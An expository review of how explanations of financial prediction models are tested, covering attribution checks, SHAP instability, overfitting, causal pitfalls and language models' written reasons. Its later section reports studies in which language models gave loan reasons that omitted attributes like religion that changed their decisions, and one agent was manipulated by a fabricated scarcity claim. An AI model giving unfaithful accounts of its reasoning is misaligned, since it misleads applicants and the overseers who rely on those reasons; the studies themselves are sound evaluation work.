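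*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan vehicle routes, combined randomization with a deletion test. In one trained network, disturbing the stop with the highest attribution changed the next decision 47% of the time, compared with 27% when the parameters were random. In another network, the figures were 49% and 12%. The study counts both results as passes, but the 27% shows that a method can score fairly well on a network that has learned nothing. Passing also shows only that an attribution depends on the trained parameters, which it can still misdescribe.

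### Data with known drivers

Researchers can also generate artificial data from a formula, train a network on it and compare the network's attributions with the formula. Hertel and colleagues did this and found that the Temporal Fusion Transformer's weights did not match the true importance of each variable.

The comparison tests an attribution method only if the network has learned the intended formula. Baer (2026), who presents software for generating such data in *xaitimesynth*, warns that a network may learn a shortcut instead. Suppose a researcher adds a large price jump to half of the series and then rescales every series to the same overall volatility. The jump accounts for part of that volatility, so the noise around it becomes smaller. A network could recognise these series by their less noisy backgrounds. A faithful explanation would then highlight the background, and the researcher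 would wrongly mark it as a mistake.

High accuracy on new data does not rule this out if those data contain the same shortcut. Success on artificial data is also weak evidence about a particular trading model, which has different inputs and parameters.

### The Heston option-pricing study

Brigo, Huang and colleagues (2021) ran the most detailed test of this kind in finance in *Interpretability in deep learning for finance*. They used the Heston model, a standard option-pricing model whose behaviour experts understand well. A call option is the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on a set date, the maturity. Its implied volatility is the volatility at which a standard formula reproduces the option's price.

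In the Heston model, the asset's price S and its variance v (volatility squared) both move randomly:

dS = √v × S × dW₁

dv = κ(θ − v) dt + σ√v × dW₂

The random shocks dW₁ and dW₂ have correlation ρ. The other parameters are the starting variance v₀, its long-run level θ, the speed κ at which it returns to that level, and σ, which controls how much the variance fluctuates. Given these five numbers, one can calculate the price of any call option.

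The researchers trained networks to do the reverse, which traders call calibration. Each network received 88 implied volatilities, one for each combination of 11 strikes and 8 maturities between 0.1 and 2 years, and estimated the five parameters. The researchers generated artificial data by drawing parameters at random and calculating the volatilities, then used 8,500 examples for training and 1,500 for testing. They compared a fully connected network, in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next, with a convolutional network, a design from image recognition that scans the grid of volatilities in small patches.

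They then applied the attribution methods LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Shapley values. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input. DeepLIFT and LRP pass contributions backwards through the network's layers. Brigo and colleagues call the first three methods local and Shapley values global, although they averaged the absolute attributions from all four over the same 1,500 test cases.

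The right answer was what experts expect from the Heston model. The starting variance, for example, should depend mostly on options that mature soon and have strikes near the current price. The Shapley values compared with these expectations as follows:

| Parameter | Options expected to matter | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ | Strikes near the price, short maturities | As expected | Longer maturities also rank highly |
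| ρ | Strikes far from the price, mainly short maturities | As expected | As expected |
| σ | Strikes far from the price, mainly short maturities | As expected | Mainly strikes near the price |
| θ | Long maturities | As expected | As expected |
| κ | Those that show how the pattern across strikes flattens at longer maturities | Consistent | Consistent |

LIME did much worse. The volatilities it ranked highest seemed scattered at random over the grid, and running it again could give different results. DeepLIFT and LRP mostly emphasised extreme strikes, often with short maturities. Brigo and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are the most reliable of the four methods. They also prefer the fully connected network, whose average test error for v₀ was 1.07%, compared with 6.47% for the convolutional one.

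The evidence against LIME is fairly strong, because its explanations change when someone reruns it, which makes them hard to use. The case against DeepLIFT and LRP is weaker, because the researchers judged those two methods on all five parameters combined but judged Shapley values separately for each parameter. When they combined the Shapley values too, the fully connected network's ten most important volatilities had short maturities and were not necessarily near the current price, which is quite similar to the DeepLIFT and LRP results.

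Expert expectations are also a difficult standard to use, because when an attribution looks wrong, either the method or the network may be at fault. Brigo and colleagues blamed the method when LIME's results looked wrong, but blamed the network when the convolutional network's Shapley values looked wrong. That network's larger error for v₀ supports blaming it, but agreement with experts generally shows only that an attribution is plausible.

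Because the pricing model is known, a numerical benchmark could have been computed. One could change a single implied volatility slightly, refit the Heston model by conventional optimisation and record how each parameter moves. Some of these results might be unstable, since very different parameters can produce similar volatilities, but they would not depend on anyone's intuition. The DeepLIFT and LRP results could then be compared fairly against them.

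### When deletion and known-truth tests disagree

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) found that deletion tests and comparisons with known drivers often favour different explanations, although ideally they would agree. The researchers generated series of 150 time steps, each consisting of noise with a pattern added at a random place. Networks had to sort the series into two classes, which differed only in the pattern's size or only in its length. Testing both differences with four kinds of pattern gave eight data sets.

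They scored three attribution methods in two ways. The known-truth score measured how well the highest attributions coincided with the pattern's location. The deletion score was

average of (confidence after deleting the least important steps − confidence after deleting the most important steps)

where confidence is the probability that the network gives to its original answer. On the known-truth score, explanations were better for the class with the larger or longer pattern in seven of the eight data sets. The deletion score favoured the other class in six of the eight. Within each data set and class, the average correlation between the two scores was between −0.18 and 0.29.

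The scores can differ because a network need not use the whole pattern. If the pattern is a sudden rise that lasts for 60 steps, the network may use only the moment of the rise. An attribution that highlights only that moment is faithful to the network but gets a poor known-truth score because it misses most of the 60 steps. Baer and colleagues mention this possibility and caution that they studied only simple series with a single variable. Their results show that a good deletion score does not establish that an explanation has identified the true signal, but they leave open which score better measures faithfulness to the network.

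Because of this difference between classes, an average score over all applicants could hide poor explanations for those rejected, the group with a legal right to reasons in the US. Lenders should report test results separately for approvals and rejections, and funds could do the same for purchases and sales.

### Repeating the explanation

Some explanations change even though the model and the input stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), a network rejects a loan application with high confidence. One run of SHAP highlights the credit amount and existing credit lines, among other features, while a second highlights savings, the checking account and credit history. Runs can differ because SHAP usually estimates Shapley values from random samples. The study used 100 reference examples, a number common in the official tutorials. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on governing AI explanations,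 makes the same criticism of LIME and says that a loan denial explanation can't be defended to a regulator if it depends on the random seed.

The simplest remedy is to use more samples until the results stop changing. Another is to replace the reference examples with a few typical ones, which made the results in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* more consistent. But those results could differ sharply from the ones based on the full reference data, so they may be less accurate.

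Retraining adds more variation. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 tree-based models of credit-card default that differed only in their random seeds. All 100 scored between 41.3% and 43.6% on a standard measure of how well a model separates customers who default from those who don't. A lender therefore has little reason, based on performance, to choose one model and its explanations over another.

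In the Bank of England staff working paper *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, Kumar, Koshiyama and colleagues (2023) examined how much the explanations of such models differ. The paper does not represent the Bank's policy. The researchers trained many networks on the same data, varying the seed and settings such as the number of units. One task was to predict default among 30,000 credit-card customers in Taiwan, and the other was to predict the daily returns of FTSE 100 shares.

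In the credit task, SHAP ranked the latest repayment status as the most important feature in 34% of the better-performing networks and as the least important in another 34%. In the share task, one company's past return ranked first in 12% of networks and last in about 31%. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, gave stable explanations of the credit data.

The credit result has a weakness. About 77.9% of the customers did not default, so a model that predicts "no default" for everyone would be equally accurate. The researchers counted networks with an accuracy above 78% as performing well, so some of those networks may have learned very little, and it would not be surprising if their explanations disagreed. Also, if the ranking used signed SHAP values, the "least important" feature could be one with a strong negative effect, and the disagreement would be about the direction of its effect.

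Kumar and colleagues also compared pairs of networks on two similarity indices, one for predictions and one for explanations. They scaled each index separately, from 0 for the least similar pair to 100 for the most similar, so a higher number for predictions does not necessarily mean that predictions were more alike than explanations. In the credit task, the estimated baseline was 74 for predictions and 53 for explanations. In the share task, it was 85 to 89 for predictions and 52 to 60 for explanations. Changing the seed lowered the explanation index more than the prediction index in the share task, but less in the credit task.

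The comparison also favors logistic regression, because its training problem normally has a single best solution, which different algorithms should all find. A harder test would fit both kinds of model to different samples of customers, because the coefficients of correlated features can then change in logistic regression too.

Kumar and colleagues recommend that developers test whether explanations are stable before using a network, and consider simpler models for important decisions. They also warn that developers can make explanations look better than the model deserves.

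More recent evidence from outside finance supports the concern about neural networks. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across 20 training runs. It measured the overlap between top-five lists as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. The overlap averaged 0.38 for a neural network, which means two or three shared features out of five, compared with 0.76 and 0.80 for two kinds of tree-based model.

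The choice of measure can hide such instability. In the freight study, the full feature rankings from different kinds of model had correlations between 0.83 and 0.98, because most of the 47 features hardly mattered in any of the models. The top-five lists had an average overlap of only 0.44. A risk team that reads only the top few reasons should ask how stable those reasons are.

Another useful check is to change the input slightly and see how the shares respond. In the toy model with a zero baseline and m = 1, trend's share is 1 − 0.75v. If volatility rises from 0.66 to 0.67, trend's share falls from 50.5% to 49.8%, and volatility becomes the top feature. A report that gave only the top feature would exaggerate this small change. Large jumps in the shares deserve more attention, but they are not always errors. If a lender's model has a sharp income cut-off, a faithful explanation should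 change when an applicant crosses it.

Stability alone is no evidence of faithfulness. A program that printed "momentum 45%" for every forecast would be perfectly stable.

### Comparing methods with one another

Feature shares may seem more trustworthy when two methods produce the same ones. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025), a study of bond default risk, goes further and uses the correlation between LIME and SHAP results to measure how interpretable a model is.

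Explanation methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can share a fault, such as testing the model on unrealistic inputs. They may also be closely related, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods. For example, Brigo and colleagues describe one common SHAP estimator as a combination of LIME and Shapley values, and another as a combination of DeepLIFT and Shapley values. Disagreement between methods also doesn't make a model uninterpretable. Anyone can read the toy model's formula, yet Shapley values can give trend a share anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the baseline.

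In credit data, how well explanation methods agree often depends on the measure of agreement. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME for a credit-risk model with 17 features. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but two random lists of ten would share about six. The rank correlation for the eight shared features was 0.43, which was not statistically significant. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. A rejected applicant could therefore receive a different main reason depending on which method the lender used.

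*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found a similar pattern in a well-known dataset of German loans. Three SHAP estimators produced the same top ten features, and LIME shared six of them. Two of the SHAP estimators ranked only seven of those ten in the same positions.

A deletion test does not always show which attribution method to believe. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, three methods scored within 0.02 of one another on how often disturbing the top-ranked stop changed the decision, yet they emphasised different kinds of information. If two methods have similar scores but one credits momentum and the other volatility, a risk team can change each of those features by a realistic amount, both alone and together with the features that normally move with it, and report how the forecast responds.

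## When a faithful explanation describes a false pattern

Feature shares can pass every attribution test and still describe a pattern that does not exist in the market. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data, and a perfect explanation of the model describes those patterns. Researchers dispute how badly very large return-prediction models overfit, but even a tiny model can overfit.

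Suppose each day's price move is a coin toss. A developer uses 100 calm days and 100 crisis days to decide, separately for each regime, whether to follow the trend or bet against it. The better choice in each regime will have been right on about 54 of the 100 days by luck. In about a quarter of such histories, the developer will choose to follow the trend in calm markets and bet on reversals in crises, much as the toy model does. "The model predicts reversals in a crisis" is then a completely faithful explanation, but the model will be right on only about half of future days.

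### RegimeFolio and economic intuition

Developers often treat an explanation that makes economic sense as evidence against overfitting. Zhang and colleagues do this for RegimeFolio. As part of a SHAP analysis, they report the importance of five groups of features in each of its three volatility regimes:

| Feature group | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 34.2% | 19.8% | 8.7% |
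| Mean reversion | 15.6% | 26.7% | 14.5% |
| Volatility | 8.9% | 23.4% | 45.6% |
| Fundamental ratios | 23.4% | 18.9% | 17.8% |
| Sector indicators | 17.9% | 11.2% | 13.4% |

Momentum ranks highest in calm markets, where Zhang and colleagues expect trends to last. Mean reversion, the tendency of prices to return to a normal level, ranks highest at medium volatility, which they consider transitional. Volatility ranks highest in crises, when investors worry most about risk. They conclude that the models capture "genuine economic relationships rather than data mining artifacts".

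The strength of this inference depends on how often a false model would also produce a ranking that makes sense. Other rankings would have been easy to explain too. If momentum had ranked first in crises, the explanation could have been that forced selling prolongs price falls. For mean reversion, it could have been that investors overreact when they panic, and for fundamental ratios, that they flee to sound companies.

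Economic intuition is much stronger evidence when an investor states it before seeing the result. Any of the five groups could come first in each of the three regimes, which gives 125 combinations. If the investor can readily explain four of the five groups coming first in every regime, 64 of the combinations, or 51%, would look sensible. Suppose the investor gives the pattern a 10% chance of being real, a real pattern produces a sensible ranking 90% of the time, and a false model is equally likely to produce any combination. Seeing a sensible ranking then raises the chance to only about 16%. If the investor had written down a single combination in advance, and a real pattern would produce it 90% of the time, seeing that combination would raise the chance to 93%.

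A false model's rankings are also unlikely to be random. RegimeFolio's decision trees can fit unpredictable returns closely. The VIX has one value per day, the same for every stock, so a deep tree can use it to pick out individual training days and memorise how a whole sector moved next. Stocks tend to move the most, and to move together, in crises, so this shortcut reduces the training error most in the high-volatility regime. A model that had learned nothing about the future could therefore still rely most on volatility in a crisis.

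There are other reasons to be cautious about the table. Fundamental ratios have a share of 18% to 23%, but the published list of inputs contains none. The sector indicators are also puzzling, because each forecaster covers only one sector, so a sector label would be the same for all its stocks.

The investment results cannot settle the matter. RegimeFolio's reported return of 137% covers 2020 to 2024, which includes the models' training period of 2020 to 2023. Zhang and colleagues also compared three ways of setting the VIX thresholds, which gave Sharpe ratios of 0.94, 1.06 and 1.17, and used the best as the headline result. That comparison covers 1,260 days, or about all five years, so it does not hold out the final year.

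RegimeFolio's ablation has a similar weakness. The Sharpe ratio fell to 0.85 without the regimes, but that version has only seven sets of forecasters, while the full system has 21 (seven sectors times three regimes). The larger system could fit the training years better even if the regimes were meaningless. RegimeFolio may still have found a real pattern, but its return in 2024 alone would be much better evidence of that than the SHAP rankings.

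### Artificial markets with nothing to find

Researchers can learn what a false model looks like by running the research process in a market with no true pattern. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, built five artificial markets to do this. In four of them, past returns contain no information about whether the next return will be positive or negative. The fifth has a pattern in recorded prices that investors cannot profit from.

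One of the four markets has volatility regimes. Its annual volatility is 10% in one state and 30% in the other, and each state lasts into the next day with probability 0.98. The size of the next move is therefore partly predictable, but its direction is not. A sound research process should find a statistically significant trading strategy there about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate of the usual test. Nikolopoulos ran several processes 1,000 times each and tested the chosen strategy both on the data used to choose it and on later data:

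| Research process | Significant in the selection data | Significant in later data |
|---|---|---|
| Random trading signals | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Rule that switches with estimated volatility | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Best of 100 random predictors | 99.2% | 5.3% |
| Signals that use the next day's return | 100% | 100% |

The third process nearly always found a "significant" predictor because it tried so many. With K independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^K, which is 40% for 10 attempts and over 99% for 100. SHAP could correctly identify the predictor that the winning strategy used, but that predictor would still be noise, as testing the strategy on later data would show.

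They do not reveal the mistake in the last row, where the process uses information from the future. On real data, such a strategy would look extremely successful in every period. An artificial market exposes the error because it contains no pattern that a process without this error could find.

Trying many settings of one model also counts as searching. Nikolopoulos tested 400 configurations of a common tree-based method in a market of pure noise. The resulting strategies were so similar that a standard measure counted them as about three independent ones. Yet the best strategy was significant 88.2% of the time in the data used to select it, compared with 4.7% in later data.

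A case study with real prices shows how a model's behaviour can change with market conditions without any useful signal. Nikolopoulos trained a deep-learning model to trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The model trades when its score is far enough from a typical value, with thresholds set from the training data. It was active on 69.4% of calm days and 88.7% of highly volatile days. A developer could truthfully report that the model becomes more active in turbulent markets, and might add that it finds more opportunities there. But after 2015 it beat holding the fund by only 0.39% a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.93).

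Nikolopoulos then ran the same process on 30 artificial series with changing volatility and no predictable returns. The model was active on 68.9% of calm days and 79.1% of volatile ones. Volatile inputs spread the scores more widely, so more of them cross the fixed thresholds. The artificial series reproduce only about half the gap in the real data, so this mechanism may not explain all of it. However, the model's performance gives no reason to attribute the rest to skill.

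The paper's abstract overstates the case studies when it says they confirm that many apparent findings are artifacts. In two of them, the suspected artifact did not appear. A stock-portfolio strategy remained profitable after adjustment for three standard risk factors, and a volatility forecast scored almost the same whether or not its validation kept the data in chronological order. The simulations show convincingly how research can go wrong, but neither they nor the case studies measure how often it does.

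Tests of this kind can also miss real patterns. In another simulation, Nikolopoulos added a true signal that appeared only after daily moves of more than three standard deviations. With about four years of later data, the test detected the signal in 4.8% to 6.5% of runs, little better than the false-alarm rate, no matter how strong the signal was. Patterns that exist only in crises also occur rarely, so failing to confirm one is weak evidence that it is false.

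### Testing the whole procedure

A research process can fail even if each of its parts works. Suppose daily returns are pure noise, and a labeling method sorts the days into those with above-average and below-average returns. A standard test for a difference between two groups has a 5% false-alarm rate when the groups are fixed in advance. Together, the method and the test will find a "bull" and a "bear" regime in practically any long series, with average returns about 1.6 standard deviations apart. The sorting and the test's arithmetic are both correct. The error is in using the same returns to create the groups and then to compare them.

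A placebo test of the whole procedure can catch such errors. The researcher simulates data that resemble the real data but lack the effect, then runs every step on them, from preparation to the final test. Bhandari (2026) used this approach in *Measuring the Arrow of Time*, a study of which markets lead others. The study's method is based on the idea that no market consistently leads the others if their price histories have the same statistical properties when played backwards. Bhandari applied the method to 26 stock indices, commodities and currencies from 2007 to 2025, and used a hidden Markov model to separate crises from calm periods.

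For the placebo, Bhandari simulated series with clustered volatility and extreme returns but no leading market. The procedure wrongly found a direction in 0% to 6% of 100 runs, depending on the test, against a nominal rate of 5%. This is reassuring, although a rate of zero suggests some tests are overcautious.

Bhandari is less clear about how fully the placebo covered the choice of regimes. According to one passage, it included the regime estimation, but others suggest that Bhandari applied the crisis dates from the real data to the simulated series. If the dates were fixed, the placebo could not detect errors caused by choosing and testing regimes on the same data. Developers who use this kind of test should re-estimate the regimes in every run.

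The order of reversing and filtering also matters. Bhandari used a filter to split each series into faster and slower movements. Most filters treat past and future differently, so they can create an apparent direction in time in data that have none. Reversing the data after filtering would leave this effect out of the comparison, so Bhandari reversed stretches of the raw returns and repeated the filtering each time.

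In a fairly simple placebo test for RegimeFolio, a tester could multiply the returns of all 34 stocks by 1 or −1 at random for each day. This would keep the size of each day's moves and their connection with the VIX but make their direction unpredictable. The tester would then recalculate the price-based features, choose the thresholds again, retrain the models and recompute the SHAP shares. If, in 60 out of 100 runs, momentum still led in calm markets and volatility in crises, the published ranking would be very weak evidence of a real pattern.

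### Why accuracy and faithfulness are not enough

A model that forecasts well on new data may not work the way the market does. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap remains however good the model and the explanation become. They call a model reliable when its predictions match what happens. Neither reliability nor faithfulness involves comparing the model's workings with the mechanism that produces the outcomes.

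In one example, networks trained to detect a viral lung infection from chest X-rays relied partly on markers at the edges of the images, because the images of infected and healthy patients came from different sources. Explanations correctly showed this reliance but did not distinguish the markers from real signs of disease. The networks' performance fell by about half at new hospitals.

Testing a model on new data exposes a misleading correlation only if the correlation fails to hold somewhere in that data. Suppose prices reverse after a crash because indebted investors have finished selling, and volatility has always been high at those times. One model uses volatility and another uses a measure of forced selling. They make the same forecasts on all available data, so no test of accuracy can distinguish them. Faithful explanations of the two models would give different accounts of the market,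 and at least one account would be wrong. To decide between them, a researcher needs a period when volatility was high without forced selling, and enough knowledge of markets to recognise it.

Oh and Jin point out that when developers build causal assumptions into a model, any causal knowledge it displays came from those assumptions. They accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses about the world, provided other evidence supports them. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) is more optimistic and compares explanations to scientific models, which can give real insight even though they simplify. But it also requires explanations to be "properly bounded and validated". In practice, both positions therefore require much the same evidence from outside the model to support a claim about markets.

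### The causal critique of factor investing

Factor investing is the practice of choosing assets by characteristics such as value or momentum. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2023), Marcos López de Prado argues that most research on it reports associations without stating what causes what. The book distinguishes chance patterns, which come from trying too many strategies, from real associations that researchers misread because their model contains the wrong variables. New data can expose the chance patterns, but a misread association may persist in every sample.

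A small example shows how. Suppose a company's quality raises its return over the month, and both quality and return attract money from funds during the same month:

return = 0.5 × quality + e

inflow = quality + return + u

Here quality, e and u are independent and have a variance of 1. A regression of return on quality alone finds the correct coefficient of 0.5 and explains 20% of the variance. If the researcher adds inflow, the regression explains 60%, but the best fit is now

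return ≈ 0.5 × inflow − 0.25 × quality

The coefficient of quality has become negative, so a faithful explanation would show that higher quality lowers the model's estimate. But an investor who sold high-quality companies for that reason would lose money on average, because quality raises returns. Choosing the model with the better fit makes this mistake more likely. Statisticians call inflow a collider because two other variables in the model affect it. Leaving out a confounder, a common cause of the factor and the return, can also give the wrong sign.

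### Does a trader need to know the cause?

Oh and Jin agree that a stable association is enough for prediction, since someone can have good reason to trust a forecast without knowing why it works. In the collider example, the second formula would forecast better than the first if the month's inflow were known in advance, even though its coefficient is misleading. The investor loses money by treating that coefficient as the effect of quality and trading on it alone.

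The association has to be one the trader can use. In Nikolopoulos's fifth artificial market, recorded prices bounce between the price at which dealers buy and the price at which they sell. A strategy of betting against the latest move was statistically significant in every simulation, including in later data. The pattern is stable, and an explanation of the strategy could be perfectly faithful, but a trader who has to buy at the higher price and sell at the lower one cannot collect the profit.

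Trading hours can have a similar effect. Bhandari describes three markets that react to the same news but close at different times. The one that closes last records some of the news a day before the others, so it appears to lead them even though it does not influence them. In the real data, US returns during crises strongly predicted the jump from Tokyo's previous close to its next opening price (a t-statistic of 12.4, where about 2 is the usual threshold). A trader who bought at the opening price would have been too late to profit from that jump, and US returns were almost no help in predicting the rest of Tokyo's trading day (1.12). European returns helped predict the rest of the day in crises (3.38), so traders may have been able to use some of the association.

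Knowing the cause also helps a trader judge how long an association will last. If volatility predicts reversals only because it accompanies forced selling, new limits on borrowing could weaken the association. A trader who knew this could reduce the position when the rules changed, instead of waiting for enough bad forecasts to distinguish a weakened association from bad luck.

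## Reasons that language models give for financial decisions

A language model can explain a trade in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a regime label or a list of feature shares. Developers use these models to read news, name the current regime, choose between strategies and propose trades. *TrustTrade* (2026) describes a standard arrangement in which language models act in turn as analysts, researcher, trader and risk manager.

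The reason a language model writes for a financial decision is further output, not a record of its computation. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word (or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces "sell" this way, and then "because debt is rising" by the same process. Researchers sometimes treat these written reasons as showing how the model decides. For example, *LiveTradeBench* (2025), a study of language models as traders, uses another language model to annotate the traders' written reasoning to investigate the "internal rationale" behind their actions.

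A language model's stated reason can affect its decision only if the model writes the reason first, because the reason then becomes part of the input to the decision. Researchers call reasoning written before the decision a chain of thought. Even then, the model can use anything else in the prompt, such as the company's name, without mentioning it.

### A language model that chooses between strategies

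Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, present a system with five experts. Each expert is a trading program that learned by trial and error to set portfolio weights. The system chooses among them in three steps:

1. A network condenses the last 22 trading days into a short list of numbers.
2. The system finds the three past periods with the most similar numbers and looks up how each expert performed over the five days that followed.
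3. A language model reads these records, together with written summaries of the experts' performance, and picks an expert.

The language model returns scores and flags in a fixed format, without a free-text reason. Asadi and Safabakhsh say that each choice can be traced to the retrieved periods. The model received those periods as evidence but may not have used them.

The experiments measure only investment results, so they do not test the reasons the language model gives for its decisions. For US stocks, the full system returned 34%, compared with 33.1% without retrieval and 25.5% without the language model. When a different language model read the same records, the return was 25.1%. The two models must have chosen differently on some days, so the records alone do not explain the choices. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be luck.

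In foreign exchange, the full system's return (4.3%), Sharpe ratio (0.88) and largest fall (2.2%) are the same, after rounding, as those of one expert, A2C, on its own. A language model that picked A2C every time, regardless of the records, would have achieved the same result. The main comparison for stocks is also puzzling, because it gives a return of 34% for the system and 26% for the "best fixed" expert, but in the paper's separate results all five experts returned more than 26%, and the best returned 38.2%.

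If the model picks expert A, a direct test of whether it relied on the records is to swap the names of A and B throughout the evidence and run the model again. A model that relied on the records should now pick B. If it still picks A, it may be responding to the name. This is plausible here because the experts are named after well-known algorithms that probably appear in language models' training data.

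### Three tests of a written reason

To see how a written reason can be tested, suppose a language model's decisions follow the toy model's formula, m(2 − 3v), so that it buys when the result is positive and sells when it is negative. At m = 1 and v = 0.5, it buys and writes that it did so because the trend is positive.

One can test a reason by changing the fact it cites. With m = −1, the formula gives −0.5 and the model sells, so the reason passes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, states this test formally. The tester changes the factors given as decisive in the reasoning, and the model's answers before and after the change should both match what the reasoning implies.

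Another test is to change a fact that is not part of the reason. If volatility rises to 0.9, the formula gives −0.7 and the model sells, although the trend is still positive. This shows that the reason was true but incomplete, because the decision also depended on volatility.

The third test is whether the reason helps someone predict decisions in new cases. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor P sees the original case x, the model's decision y and a new case x′, and guesses the new decision. It then guesses again with the explanation e:

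without the reason: ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

with the reason: ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

The reason is useful if the second guess is right more often. In the toy example, suppose m is 1 or −1 with equal probability and v is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A predictor that always repeats "buy" is right half the time. One that follows the stated reason and looks at the trend is right two thirds of the time. The reason therefore adds about 17 percentage points of accuracy, even though it is incomplete.

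### Loan decisions and the facts that reasons omit

The most detailed financial evidence comes from changing facts that a model doesn't cite in its reasons. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models from 2025 using up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. A language model first suggested attributes that might affect decisions. It then wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in one attribute, and the tested model decided on both.

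Some decisions flip by chance when the wording changes, but chance flips should be about equally common in both directions. The researchers therefore tested whether significantly more decisions flipped one way than the other. If they did, and the model cited the attribute in no more than 30% of the flipped pairs, the researchers counted the attribute as an unverbalized bias. "Bias" here means any systematic effect on decisions, fair or not.

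| Attribute that raised approvals | Models affected | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 points |
| Proficient English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 points |
| Formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 points |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 points |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 points |

Changing one sentence about an applicant's religious affiliation changed some decisions by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the model's reasoning for one pair of applications, the same debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem in one version and was outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where the decision changed.

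That percentage probably overstates how often the stated reasons left out religion when it mattered. The reported p-value implies about 350 flipped pairs, roughly 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. If the 130 were accidents, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips caused by religion. A model that cited religion every time it mattered would then cite it in about 26% of flipped pairs, still below the 30% threshold. The observed 12.4% is about half of that, so the model probably did omit religion in some cases where it mattered. Testers could estimate the number of accidental flips by rewording applications without changing any attribute.

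The procedure works fairly well in tests where the model's biases are known in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply biases either secretly or openly. Their method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones.

A model can mention an attribute and still give an unfaithful reason. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' backgrounds but dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts such a dismissal as citing the attribute, so Grok could pass even if the attribute had changed its decision.

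### Whether reasons predict new decisions

Results conflict on whether models' explanations of themselves help predict their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they do, in tests that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In an experiment with a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, the benefit shrank as the case being predicted differed in more respects from the one explained. The study also compared each model's explanations with those written by other models, which is a useful control because an explanation that only supplies general knowledge should help regardless of which model wrote it.

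*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit to any of five predictors from the explanations of a small and a large Qwen model. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the explanations became confident, specific and often wrong. This study looked at odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, whereas the experiment with Qwen3-32B changed a few details of a case. A loan application is more like such a case than a trade based on a long news report is, so the encouraging result with Qwen3-32B may apply better to lending than to trading.

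### Comparing reasons with attributions

Researchers can also check a stated reason against feature attributions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, used four small open models to predict company bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of financial licences. They asked each model whether a feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect, and compared the answer with the direction shown by the model's SHAP values. Random answers would match the SHAP direction about 33% of the time.

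| Model | Agreement, direction only | Agreement, with a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the names of features, such as "profit" or "liabilities", and suggest replacing the names with neutral codes. The results are poor, but they do not directly measure whether a model's reason for one decision is faithful, because the researchers asked about each feature in general, without showing the model a case. The models were also weak forecasters, with average AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.64. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study of Lending Club loans, treats self-explanations as "unverified rationales" that need checking.

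A safer use might be to let a conventional model make the decision and have a language model put that model's attributions into words. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) recommends this role for credit decisions, but the language model can still misstate the attributions. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters received the four main drivers of a credit prediction, with their signs, and described three factors as raising the risk when the attributions showed them lowering it. This was one audited case with a very small model, so it is weak evidence of how often the error occurs. Before sending any letter, lenders could catch such errors with a program that compares each factor and direction in the text with the original numbers. US guidance on banks' models excludes generative AI, so it gives banks there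 no standard for this use.

A reason can also describe the evidence accurately and still support a bad decision. *Loyal Agents* (2026) tested language models that act for a client while another party tries to manipulate them. One model went ahead with a financial product solely because of the other party's fabricated claim that few allocations remained. More often, the models read the legitimate evidence correctly but drew a conclusion that it did not support. A faithfulness score does not detect that error, so the study scores decision accuracy separately.

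### Reading internal features

Another approach is to examine the numbers in the model's hidden layers instead of the text it writes. A single number rarely has one clear meaning, because a language model represents more concepts than a layer has numbers. Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, who work in quantitative analytics at Barclays, apply a method called a sparse autoencoder to financial tasks in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). The paper does not represent the bank's views.

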